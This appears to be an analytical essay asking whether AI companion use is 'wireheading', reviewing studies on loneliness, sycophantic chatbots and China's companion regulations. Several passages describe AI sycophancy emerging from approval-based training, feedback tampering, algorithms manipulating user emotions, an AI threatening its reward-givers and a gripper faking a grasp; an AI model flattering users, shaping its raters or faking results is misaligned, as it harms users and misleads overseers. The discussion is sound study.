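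There are good reasons to doubt the label. Berridge's rats showed that they wanted something by working for it, which is different from feeling sad at parting. A person can be sad on the last day of a holiday without wanting to book another, and someone who checks his phone 200 times a day may feel no sadness when he puts it down. The average rise in sadness also came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. The classification uses only the direction of each change and ignores its size, so anyone who grew a little bored over the month and was then a little sorry to finish would count as showing signs of dependency.

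Some users of the cold chatbot also showed this pattern. In the first version of the paper, Kirk and colleagues estimated that one more person would show it for every 20 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and that the odds were 1.32 times as high with a warm version. These figures imply rates of roughly 26% for warm versions and 21% for cold ones. About four-fifths of the cases among users of the warm versions would therefore have occurred even with a chatbot designed to avoid a relationship.

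Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment by what people did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had only one session. But people said goodbye about as often to the cold versions as to the warm ones, perhaps because they were curious how such a formal system would reply.

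What people said about their future use is a better sign of wanting. After a month with a warm version, participants rated their likelihood of seeking companionship or emotional support from AI about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had used a cold one. A single session had no such effect a month later. Repeated use therefore seems to have created some demand, as Parfit's drug did, but far more weakly and with no measurable benefit to health. The trial did not follow people to see whether they acted on this intention.

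### What surveys of companion users show

The people in these trials had not sought out an AI companion. Surveys can include people who have, but it is hard to tell from surveys how much of what they find is an effect of the companion and how much reflects the kind of person who uses one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Heavier users reported higher well-being. At the same level of use, people who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest, and the difference was larger for those who used it most intensively or confided in it most.

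According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), the researchers compared chatbot companionship to "social snacks" or junk food because it briefly relieves loneliness without meeting people's long-term needs. If the comparison also implies that chatbots reduce people's desire for human company, that is a causal claim that a single survey cannot support. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, unhappy people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company.

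In press coverage of the paper, Stanford University (2026) announced that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the paper's regression shows nearly the reverse. Heavier use went with higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.25 for someone with an average number of close friends and relatives, 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. People with few close ties had lower well-being overall and were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the association between companionship use and lower well-being was about equally strong whatever the size of a person's network. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that companions are worst for isolated people, or that they make up for the isolation.

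SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) makes a similar mistake in claiming that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect to confiding in a person. In the survey, willingness to confide was associated with slightly higher well-being for most users, and with lower well-being only for those who used chatbots mainly for companionship. That negative association appeared when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main purpose, but it was not statistically significant when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots instead.

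### A year of companion use

Following the same people over time gives a better idea of what comes first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used their chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship at the follow-up. Heavier users at the follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

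This is the pattern that displacement would produce, but the effect is tiny. Each additional standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time socializing in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being. The researchers measured in-person time only at the follow-up, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot took time away from friends or filled time that was already empty.

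Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and looked for effects in both directions. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The study also used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who scored lower on it later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly lower their scores.

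The evidence is therefore stronger that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. Both could be true, with loneliness and chatbot use each increasing the other. But something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could also increase both over the same few months.

Heavier users in these studies tend to report feeling worse, which doesn't look like a bypassed signal either. If a chatbot had stopped a user from feeling lonely, she would report feeling fine while her friendships lapsed. The chatbot may relieve loneliness for an hour, but the feeling seems to come back.

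### What happens when people give AI up

An experiment that takes AI away can test displacement more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

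Random assignment makes this the best evidence of displacement so far, but it has weaknesses. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this and got similar results, though no correction can fully recover the missing answers. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. And those who used AI for the most hours a day did not benefit most, as they should have if it had been taking up time they would otherwise have spent with friends.

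More surprisingly, about 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. In 7.7% of the answers about how their social lives had changed, people described asking a friend, relative or colleague for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe.

A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and gets a good one has not wireheaded on any definition, because he wanted a recipe and got one. But he loses the phone call in which his mother would have told him the recipe and then asked how he was. He had not set out to have that conversation, so none of his wants go unfulfilled when it doesn't happen. AI use can therefore displace human contact even when it gives people what they wanted, and someone looking only for false satisfaction would miss this.

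The experiment also bears on whether AI numbs loneliness. If it did, losing access to it should have made people lonelier, at least until they found other company, but they became less lonely. People who rely on a companion every night might well react differently, so repeating the experiment with them would be a much stronger test.

### Feeling understood by a chatbot that agrees

Some of the best evidence for a bypassed signal comes from chatbots that agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with. The participants then talked about the problem with either a sycophantic AI, designed to affirm their views, or a neutral one. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that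 they had discussed the problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to make the friend or relative they had named understand them. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.

People may feel they have talked enough because a chatbot has used up their motive to ring a friend, or, reasonably, because the conversation has dealt with the problem. But when Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group to rate the two chatbots, the sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support, recognising people's strengths and making them feel certain, and no higher for practical advice or new perspectives. People who wanted help with the problem felt better supported but had not received more help.

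In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users were slightly less satisfied but did not spend any less time with other people, which supports the superstimulus account more than the bypassed-signal account.

The trial also comes close to the kind of test that claims about human superstimuli usually lack. The researchers varied one cue, agreement, while keeping the instructions about tone and style the same, and compared the AI with the people in users' lives. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by those people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the difference was 0.13 points. On this measure, the sycophantic chatbot nearly equalled friends and family but did not surpass them, so calling it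 a *super*stimulus would be premature.

Feeling understood by the AI also grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues' trial did vary access to earlier conversations, and this made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found the AI. A user who wants only a sympathetic reply loses nothing if the chatbot doesn't remember them. But if Ben wants somebody who knows how his week went, he could increasingly feel that he has this even when the chatbot has stored nothing about him.

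### Who benefits

Many people may use AI companions as a pastime rather than to relieve loneliness. In a survey of 404 regular companion users that MIT Media Lab describes, only 12% were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. The obvious reading is that many of these users enjoy the apps and get what they want from them.

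Lonely users are harder to assess. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who began with poorer social health found the AI less engaging than others did, but expressed more interest in AI companionship afterwards. They may have wanted it without much liking it, or they may have been realistic, since someone with few friends has more reason to consider a companion she finds mediocre.

In the trial, Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether a warm chatbot and personal conversations affected some kinds of people more than others, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Heavy users of AI and people who already liked the idea of a warm chatbot became more attached, whichever version they used.

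Interviews suggest that personal circumstances matter in ways such tests may miss. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, so some users do well and others badly. This is plausible, but the volunteers' own accounts cannot show how they would have fared without the AI.

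The best-supported benefit of AI companions is brief relief, which is worth something to a person having a bad night. There is much less evidence of lasting benefit. The main evidence is the Replika trial, whose participants followed a structured programme that most users of companion apps do not have.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

An AI companion can become flattering without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of their replies. A person compares two replies, or gives one a thumbs-up, and the developer uses many such judgements to build a model that predicts approval. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with higher predicted approval.

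Approval is a proxy for the user's good, and it can come from more than one source. Suppose a user's rating is the sum of how much a reply helps (*h*) and how pleasant it is to hear (*p*):

rating = *h* + *p*

An honest reply that questions the user's plan might have *h* = 6 and *p* = 1, for a rating of 7. A reply that praises the plan might have *h* = 4 and *p* = 4, for a rating of 8. Training on ratings favours the praise, although it helps the user less. Over many rounds, the chatbot's replies drift towards whatever raises ratings most easily, which is usually agreeing with people rather than giving them better advice.

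People tend to choose chatbots that agree with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to cite objective advice.

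The timing of ratings matters too. Developers typically collect them after short, isolated conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings taken after the first conversation would have put the warm versions 11 points ahead, nearly three times their lead a month later. A developer who relied on those early ratings would choose a warm version for an advantage that mostly wears off and brings no measurable improvement in health.

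Commercial models have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on approval would explain this, but so would a deliberate decision to make products friendlier. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a strength of 0.28. People liked moderate warmth best, so companies may still gain approval by making their models somewhat warmer, but not by making them as warm as possible. Warmer models also tend to agree with users more. The average sycophancy score of the researchers' model rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting tested, −1.5, to 88.6% at the warmest, 1.5.

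Here the user's satisfaction is the measurement channel, and the chatbot can manipulate it. A chatbot trained on approval can make the conversation pleasant without changing the rest of the user's life, much as the domes changed only the air around Armstrong's barometers. The user's rating still describes the conversation accurately. The user isn't necessarily wireheading, because he may have wanted only a pleasant chat. In that case, if the rating was meant to measure whether the product was doing him good, the failure is the developer's.

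Collecting ratings after a month instead of a day would correct for novelty, but not for any change the product had made in what its users want. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study became more interested in AI companionship after using a warm chatbot, so later ratings would come partly from people whose tastes the chatbot had shaped. This would resemble feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the person whose judgements train it, although the chatbot would not need to plan it.

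A developer could instead check things that a pleasant conversation cannot easily improve, such as whether users still see their friends and whether they return to the habit after a break. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is a first attempt at checking whether users return. Two weeks after it ended, people who had gone without AI for a fortnight reported using it less than the one-day group did. But about half of the participants shared their ChatGPT records, and these showed no significant difference between the groups.

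## What the cases share, and whether the word should cover companions

We can ask the same five questions about a rat at a pedal, a chess program with a rewired sensor and a man talking to a chatbot. Does the technology reach the signal directly or through the senses? Does the signal stop tracking the goal? Whose goal is it? Does the person endorse the result once he knows the facts? Does the technology displace the real thing?

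| Case | Route to the signal | Stops tracking the goal? | Whose goal? | Endorsed when informed? | Crowds out the real thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry rat with a pedal | direct | yes | the rat's, as observers judge it | unknowable | yes, at some electrode sites |
| The 1986 patient's erotic use of her stimulator | electrode, probably imitating touch | yes | hers | no, judging by her pleas for limits | yes |
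| Stimulation for nerve pain | direct | it had stopped already | the patient's | yes | no |
| Chess program that rewires its sensor | direct | yes | its designer's | does not apply | yes |
| Metoyer's agent with a free button | direct | yes | its designer's | does not apply | yes |
| Beetle on a bottle | senses | yes | the beetle's, as observers judge it | unknowable | yes, for a time |
| Diet cola, for the taste | senses | no | the drinker's | yes | no |
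| Experience machine, for someone who wants real friends | electrodes, through simulated experience | yes | the user's | usually no | yes |
| Parfit's drug | injection, which is itself what the addict wants | no | the addict's | no | no |
| ChatGPT, asked for a recipe | senses | no | the user's | yes | sometimes |
| Companion, for someone who wants conversation | senses | no | the user's | probably | sometimes |
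| Companion, for someone who wants to be cared about | senses | yes, if the loneliness lifts | the user's | varies | sometimes |

One word isn't enough because the answers don't always go together. Stimulation for nerve pain is as direct as the stimulation the rat received, but the patient endorses it. Parfit's addict gets the drug he wants and still objects.

In the cases that almost everyone readily calls wireheading, the signal no longer tracks the goal, and the goal itself is neglected. Both can be true of a companion for one user and neither for another. The first depends on what the user wants, and the second depends on how he spends the rest of his week.

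### How far the word has already stretched

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Yampolskiy treats drugs, including caffeine and painkillers, as a classic form of human wireheading. He then broadens the definition to include what he calls counterfeit utility, with examples such as forged money, copied homework, paid-for product reviews, fake designer goods and sex with contraception. He also describes television, films, books and video games as "delusion boxes". In his view, people who produce counterfeit utility seek the reward directly without doing anything productive, so they don't benefit society.

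Calling forgery wireheading changes whose goal counts. A forger who buys a car with fake notes gets a real car, so he has failed the seller rather than himself. Tyler also applies the word to bank robbers and to companies that use accounting fraud to raise their share price. Yampolskiy thinks people object to wireheading because goods are scarce, and that they would mind wireheads less if intelligent machines supplied nearly unlimited wealth. Nozick's objection to the experience machine would apply however much wealth there was, because the user would still have no real friends. The word therefore already covers two complaints, that somebody is failing himself and that he is failing other people.

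In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and a co-author count computer games and social networks as "reward hacking", since a well-designed score can give intense pleasure without any device in the brain. They also include risky driving, extreme sports and most crime. They suggest that alcoholism is declining in Russia as people find better alternatives, such as social networks and games. If that is right, a mild form of reward hacking is replacing a deadly one, and using the same word for both hides the improvement.

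Some people go further and treat AI companions as the central case of wireheading. One contributor to an online discussion of AI partners calls them the real wireheading, as opposed to the electrode, which few people would accept. The contributor understands the argument that an AI partner would never push anyone to grow, but admits to wanting to feel good all the time with as little effort as possible.

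Hibbard thinks the delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat's pedal for an agent that learns from reward, because in both cases an action raises the reward the agent receives. An agent without a reward signal has no exact equivalent, but he finds it natural to extend the word "wireheading" to such agents. Extending it next to a person with a television, and then to a person with a chatbot, is a small and reasonable step each time, though a person with a chatbot is very different from a rat pressing a pedal.

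### The case for including companions

Suppose a companion quiets a woman's loneliness every evening while her need for connection stays unmet. Her loneliness was the narrow channel that carried information about her relationships, and it no longer does. This fits the measurement-channel definition well, even though the companion works through conversation rather than a wire. *Defining AI wireheading* counts an AI that threatens the people who decide its reward as a clear case, and a threat also works through conversation.

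Other common words don't describe this failure. "Addiction" suggests that the user struggles to stop, and "deception" suggests that she believes something false. A woman who calmly opens the app, knows that it is software and feels better for it has neither problem. She is also unlikely to complain, because the app relieves the feeling that would have made her complain.

Companions are also far easier to get than electrodes. Turchin and his co-author put the cost of deep brain stimulation at $30,000 to $50,000, which rules it out for recreation. In The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend*, the writer paid about $90 for a year of Replika's Platinum plan. If both could suppress loneliness, companions would suppress it in far more people, so it would be odd to reserve the word "wireheading" for a device that almost nobody will own.

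The damage might also last. Psychiatric Times (2026) warns that intimacy with a chatbot takes no patience or compromise, and so "may deskill heavy users". Someone who had lost the habit of compromise would find friendship harder even after her loneliness came back. The commentary offers this as a possibility, and testing it would take a long study.

The case for extending the word to companions rests on a weak premise, that they silence the signal of loneliness. Trials have found that companions relieve loneliness briefly, with little sign that the relief lasts for weeks, and a silenced signal should stay silent. The writer in The Yale Review had the opposite experience. Her Replika frustrated her so much that she became desperate to talk to a man she was attracted to. But she had plenty of friends and was using it for an assignment from her editor, and she could see how somebody without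 human options might keep talking to it.

### The case for leaving them out

Unlike an electrode, a companion can give real help, and a user may know exactly what it is and want exactly what she gets from it. Anyone who calls that user a wirehead is either describing her wrongly or judging her by what they think she should want instead of by her own goal.

A more general objection is that "wireheading" conveys little information if it covers electrodes, crisps and chatbots. Someone told only that a product is a wirehead device would not know how it works, since it might act on a nerve, a tongue or a wish for company. She would not know whether to expect self-neglect, weight gain, fewer friends or no harm at all. She also would not know what to do about it, because each remedy works for only one of the products. A doctor can lower an electrode's current, a manufacturer can change a crisp's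 recipe, and a developer can stop training a chatbot on approval.

Some broad words are still useful. "Poison" covers arsenic, carbon monoxide and too much paracetamol, which act differently and need different treatment, but everyone who hears the word expects harm. The widest sense of "wireheading" does not imply harm, because it includes books and contraception.

### Concept creep and the noncentral fallacy

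In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam traced how researchers in his field had widened six concepts, including trauma, bullying and addiction. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. "Wireheading" has crept in both directions, from electric current to conversation, and from a rat that ignores its food to somebody who has a pleasant evening with an app.

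Haslam did not argue that concept creep is always a mistake. When people began to call emotional cruelty "abuse", they arguably recognised a harm they had overlooked. So the older, narrower meaning of "wireheading" is not enough reason to reject the new one, which might be worth having.

Calling AI companions wireheading risks what the blogger Scott Alexander called the noncentral fallacy in a 2012 essay. Someone puts a thing in a category whose typical member provokes a strong reaction, then expects the same reaction to the thing, although it lacks the features that justified the reaction. One of Alexander's examples is calling Martin Luther King a criminal. King did break laws, but the word brings to mind someone who preys on others. Similarly, "wireheading" brings to mind a starving rat, but someone who uses an AI companion may still have dinner with friends.

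That picture was exaggerated from the start, though Yampolskiy repeats it as fact. Turchin and his co-author cite Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for the claim that rats pressed a lever for cocaine until they died, but Olds and Milner used electric current.

Because of the fallacy, calling the use of a companion "wireheading" doesn't establish that it is harmful, so a critic who thinks a companion is harming someone has to identify the harm. Companions may still be harmful, and the word may still fit some users.

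### What a better definition would have to do

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave four criteria for judging an explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also have exact rules and be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general truths. Simplicity also counts, but less than the other three.

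Carnap's example was fish. Everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales. The narrower concept was better because zoologists could say much more that was true of all the animals it covered.

The widest sense of "wireheading" does badly by Carnap's standards, since it has no exact rules and hardly anything is true of all its cases. The strict sense does better, at least for machines. Africa and Ting can generalise that the remedy in every case it covers is to keep the agent away from its reward channel. A sense that included some companion users would need to support a generalisation of its own.

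### The dispute over social media addiction

Psychologists are having a similar argument about "social media addiction". The major diagnostic systems do not recognise it, and researchers usually measure it by adapting questionnaires about drugs, including questions on tolerance, withdrawal and relapse. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues tested whether the resemblance to addiction extends from the symptoms to the underlying processes.

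Researchers repeatedly let people choose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok, and used these choices to estimate how much each person wanted it. In the first experiment, 95 people worked for time on TikTok in one session and on Netflix in another, and showed no clear difference in how much they wanted the two. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok because people liked it less, whereas the standard theory of addiction predicts that the gap opens because wanting rises. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not, and again found no clear difference in wanting.

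This finding is tentative, because Gunschera and colleagues grade the evidence for equal wanting in both comparisons as only "anecdotal". Showing TikTok in grey and without sound also made it much less pleasant, by about one standard deviation, but did not change their estimate of wanting, so the estimate may miss some real differences. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that heavy TikTok use works like heroin, even though the questionnaires look alike.

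The label "addictive" still has some value. Gunschera and colleagues note that "addictive" use is more strongly associated with a higher risk of poor mental health, including suicidal thoughts, than time spent on the platforms is. A questionnaire about addictive use can therefore identify people in trouble and still mislead a therapist about what keeps them there. There is no such evidence for "wireheading" among companion users. For the word to help in the same way, someone would have to define what distinguishes a wireheading user and test whether it predicts anything.

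### Strict, qualified or separate words

The simplest policy is to keep "wireheading" for cases where something acts on the reward mechanism itself. Such cases are fairly clear in brains but less so in machines. Africa and Ting, who use the word strictly, mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as ordinary reward hacking, but faking what the camera showed is very close to setting a barometer to read high. The case arguably fits their own formula for wireheading, if the state that matters is whether the gripper is holding the object.

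Researchers on reward tampering tend to prefer separate words for separate faults. Everitt and Hutter note that other writers call tampering with a reward program "wireheading", but they mostly use more specific terms themselves. In their definition, a user assumes that certain conditions will hold, for example that the agent will not interfere with its reward program or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. This way of defining terms is worth copying because anyone who accuses an agent of tampering has to say which condition it broke.

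Separate words also make it easier to say who did what. Everitt and Hutter mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If the algorithms do this, and their task was to provide useful content, they are tampering with their own reward through users' feelings. Simply calling this wireheading would leave it unclear whether the wirehead was the algorithm or the user.

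For people, the separate words might be direct stimulation, superstimulus, flattery, created demand, displacement and loss of social skill. They are plainer than "wireheading", and most suggest a remedy. But using them separately can obscure a connection between faults. If a woman lets her friendships lapse because a companion has relieved her loneliness, "relief" and "displacement" describe the two changes but not that one caused the other.

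A qualified sense of "wireheading" could keep that connection. On this proposal, someone wireheads with a companion if four conditions hold:

1. She wants something beyond the feeling of company, such as a person who knows her and cares about her.
2. She uses the companion to relieve the feeling that this is missing, and the feeling stays low for weeks while the want goes unmet.
3. Because the feeling has faded, she does less to get what she wants.
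4. If she saw all this clearly, she would not endorse it.

The requirement that the user want something beyond the feeling excludes the pure hedonist. The requirement that she do less to get it excludes someone who has no prospect of human company and uses the companion to dull the pain. The condition about endorsement excludes someone who has decided, knowing what she is giving up, that close friends are more trouble than they are worth. This last exclusion is the weakest, because the companion may have helped to change her mind, so we should also ask what she wanted before she started using it.

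### Three users

The people and figures here are invented. Each person has used a companion for six months. The table gives loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10 and the number of evenings a month spent with other people.

| User | What the user wants | Loneliness, before and after | Evenings with others, before and after | View when shown the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | to talk about old films after her friends have gone to bed | 5, then 4 | 8, then 8 | glad of it |
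| Emil | a close friend in a new city | 7, then 3 | 6, then 1 | wishes he had kept going out |
| Farah | a close friend in a new city | 7, then 8 | 6, then 1 | has deleted the app three times and reinstalled it |

Dora is not wireheading. She wanted conversation about films, she gets it, and she sees her friends as often as before.

Emil seems to meet all four conditions. He used to go to a climbing club on evenings when his flat felt too quiet, and it no longer feels quiet. He knows that the chatbot is not the friend he wanted. It is less certain that the chatbot caused him to stop climbing. If he stopped because he hurt his knee, his figures would look the same. To find out, somebody would have to ask him, or take the chatbot away and see whether he started going out again.

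Farah is the worst off of the three, but her case does not count as wireheading in the qualified sense, because her loneliness still reflects her life accurately. She knows that she has lost touch with people, minds it a good deal, and keeps reopening the app. Her problem is that she depends on the app and it displaces her contact with people. Excluding her case is a real drawback of the qualified sense, since some people will take "not wireheading" to mean "not serious".

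But the distinction does suggest different remedies, which is the sort of fruitfulness Carnap had in mind. Emil no longer has the loneliness that used to prompt him to see people, so a monthly note of whom he has seen might help. Farah already knows what such a note would contain, so she is more likely to need help stopping.

The qualified sense of "wireheading" therefore seems worth keeping for people like Emil, as long as whoever uses it states the conditions. Separate words describe Farah's case better, and Dora's case needs none of these terms. "AI companions are wireheading" describes a type of product poorly, because the same app could produce all three outcomes. A claim about one person, such as "Emil has been wireheading since March", could be true, and his friends could check it.

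### The line in China's rules

China has regulated companions without using any such concept. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on April 10, 2026, that took effect on July 15. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates them in full. The measures apply to public services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The rules therefore probably don't cover a man asking a general assistant for a recipe, even if he would otherwise have called his mother.

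The measures allow providers to sell companionship, and Article 6 encourages them to expand it for elderly people. But under Article 10, a service's objectives may not include replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction and dependence. Article 8 covers conduct and prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships.

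What that clause in Article 8 prohibits depends on whether its parts are joined by "and" or "or". Geopolitechs and a law firm summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), use "and". The Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also reads as one combined offence, in which a service flatters users into dependence and damages their relationships. But an English summary on a Chinese government site, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), uses "or". If "or" is correct, a service that made Dora dependent would break this clause even if she kept her friends, whereas under "and" it would not. "And" is the likelier reading because the fuller versions agree on it.

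Purpose is hard to prove, since few companies write down that they hope to replace their users' friends. A regulator would probably have to infer it from a product's features. Replika, for example, offered the writer in The Yale Review a reward every time she opened the app, including a hoodie for Matt after a seven-day streak. The December 2025 draft from 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the Cyberspace Administration, used the phrase "design goals", which the final text changed to service objectives. The new wording arguably makes it easier to consider how a company runs a service after launch, as well as what it set out to build.

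The final text also changed the rules for particular groups. It dropped the draft's ban on services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, but it prohibits virtual relatives and virtual partners for anyone under 18.

When a provider sees signs of overdependence, Article 18 requires it to remind the user conspicuously that an AI is generating the content. After two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind the user to watch the time, whereas the draft would have required it to tell the user to pause. Neither reminder would help Emil much, because he already knows that he is talking to an AI and might never talk for two hours at a stretch. Farah might benefit more from Article 19, which requires a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and bars it from keeping the user talking.

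Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Article 23 lists the assessment's main topics, including the number of users, how long they stay, their ages and how the provider handles emergencies. The list ends with a general item for other important matters, but it does not mention whether users still see other people. A provider could therefore complete the assessment without looking for the harm to real relationships that Article 8 prohibits. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can shut the service down and fine the provider. Latham & Watkins puts the usual fine at about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 when the violation harms someone's life or health.

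The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures still need clearer core concepts, and propose combining a general definition with a list of examples. They also criticise the measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and want regulators to consider a person's mental state. The extra protections are for minors and the elderly, so Emil and Farah would get none of them if they are in their thirties.
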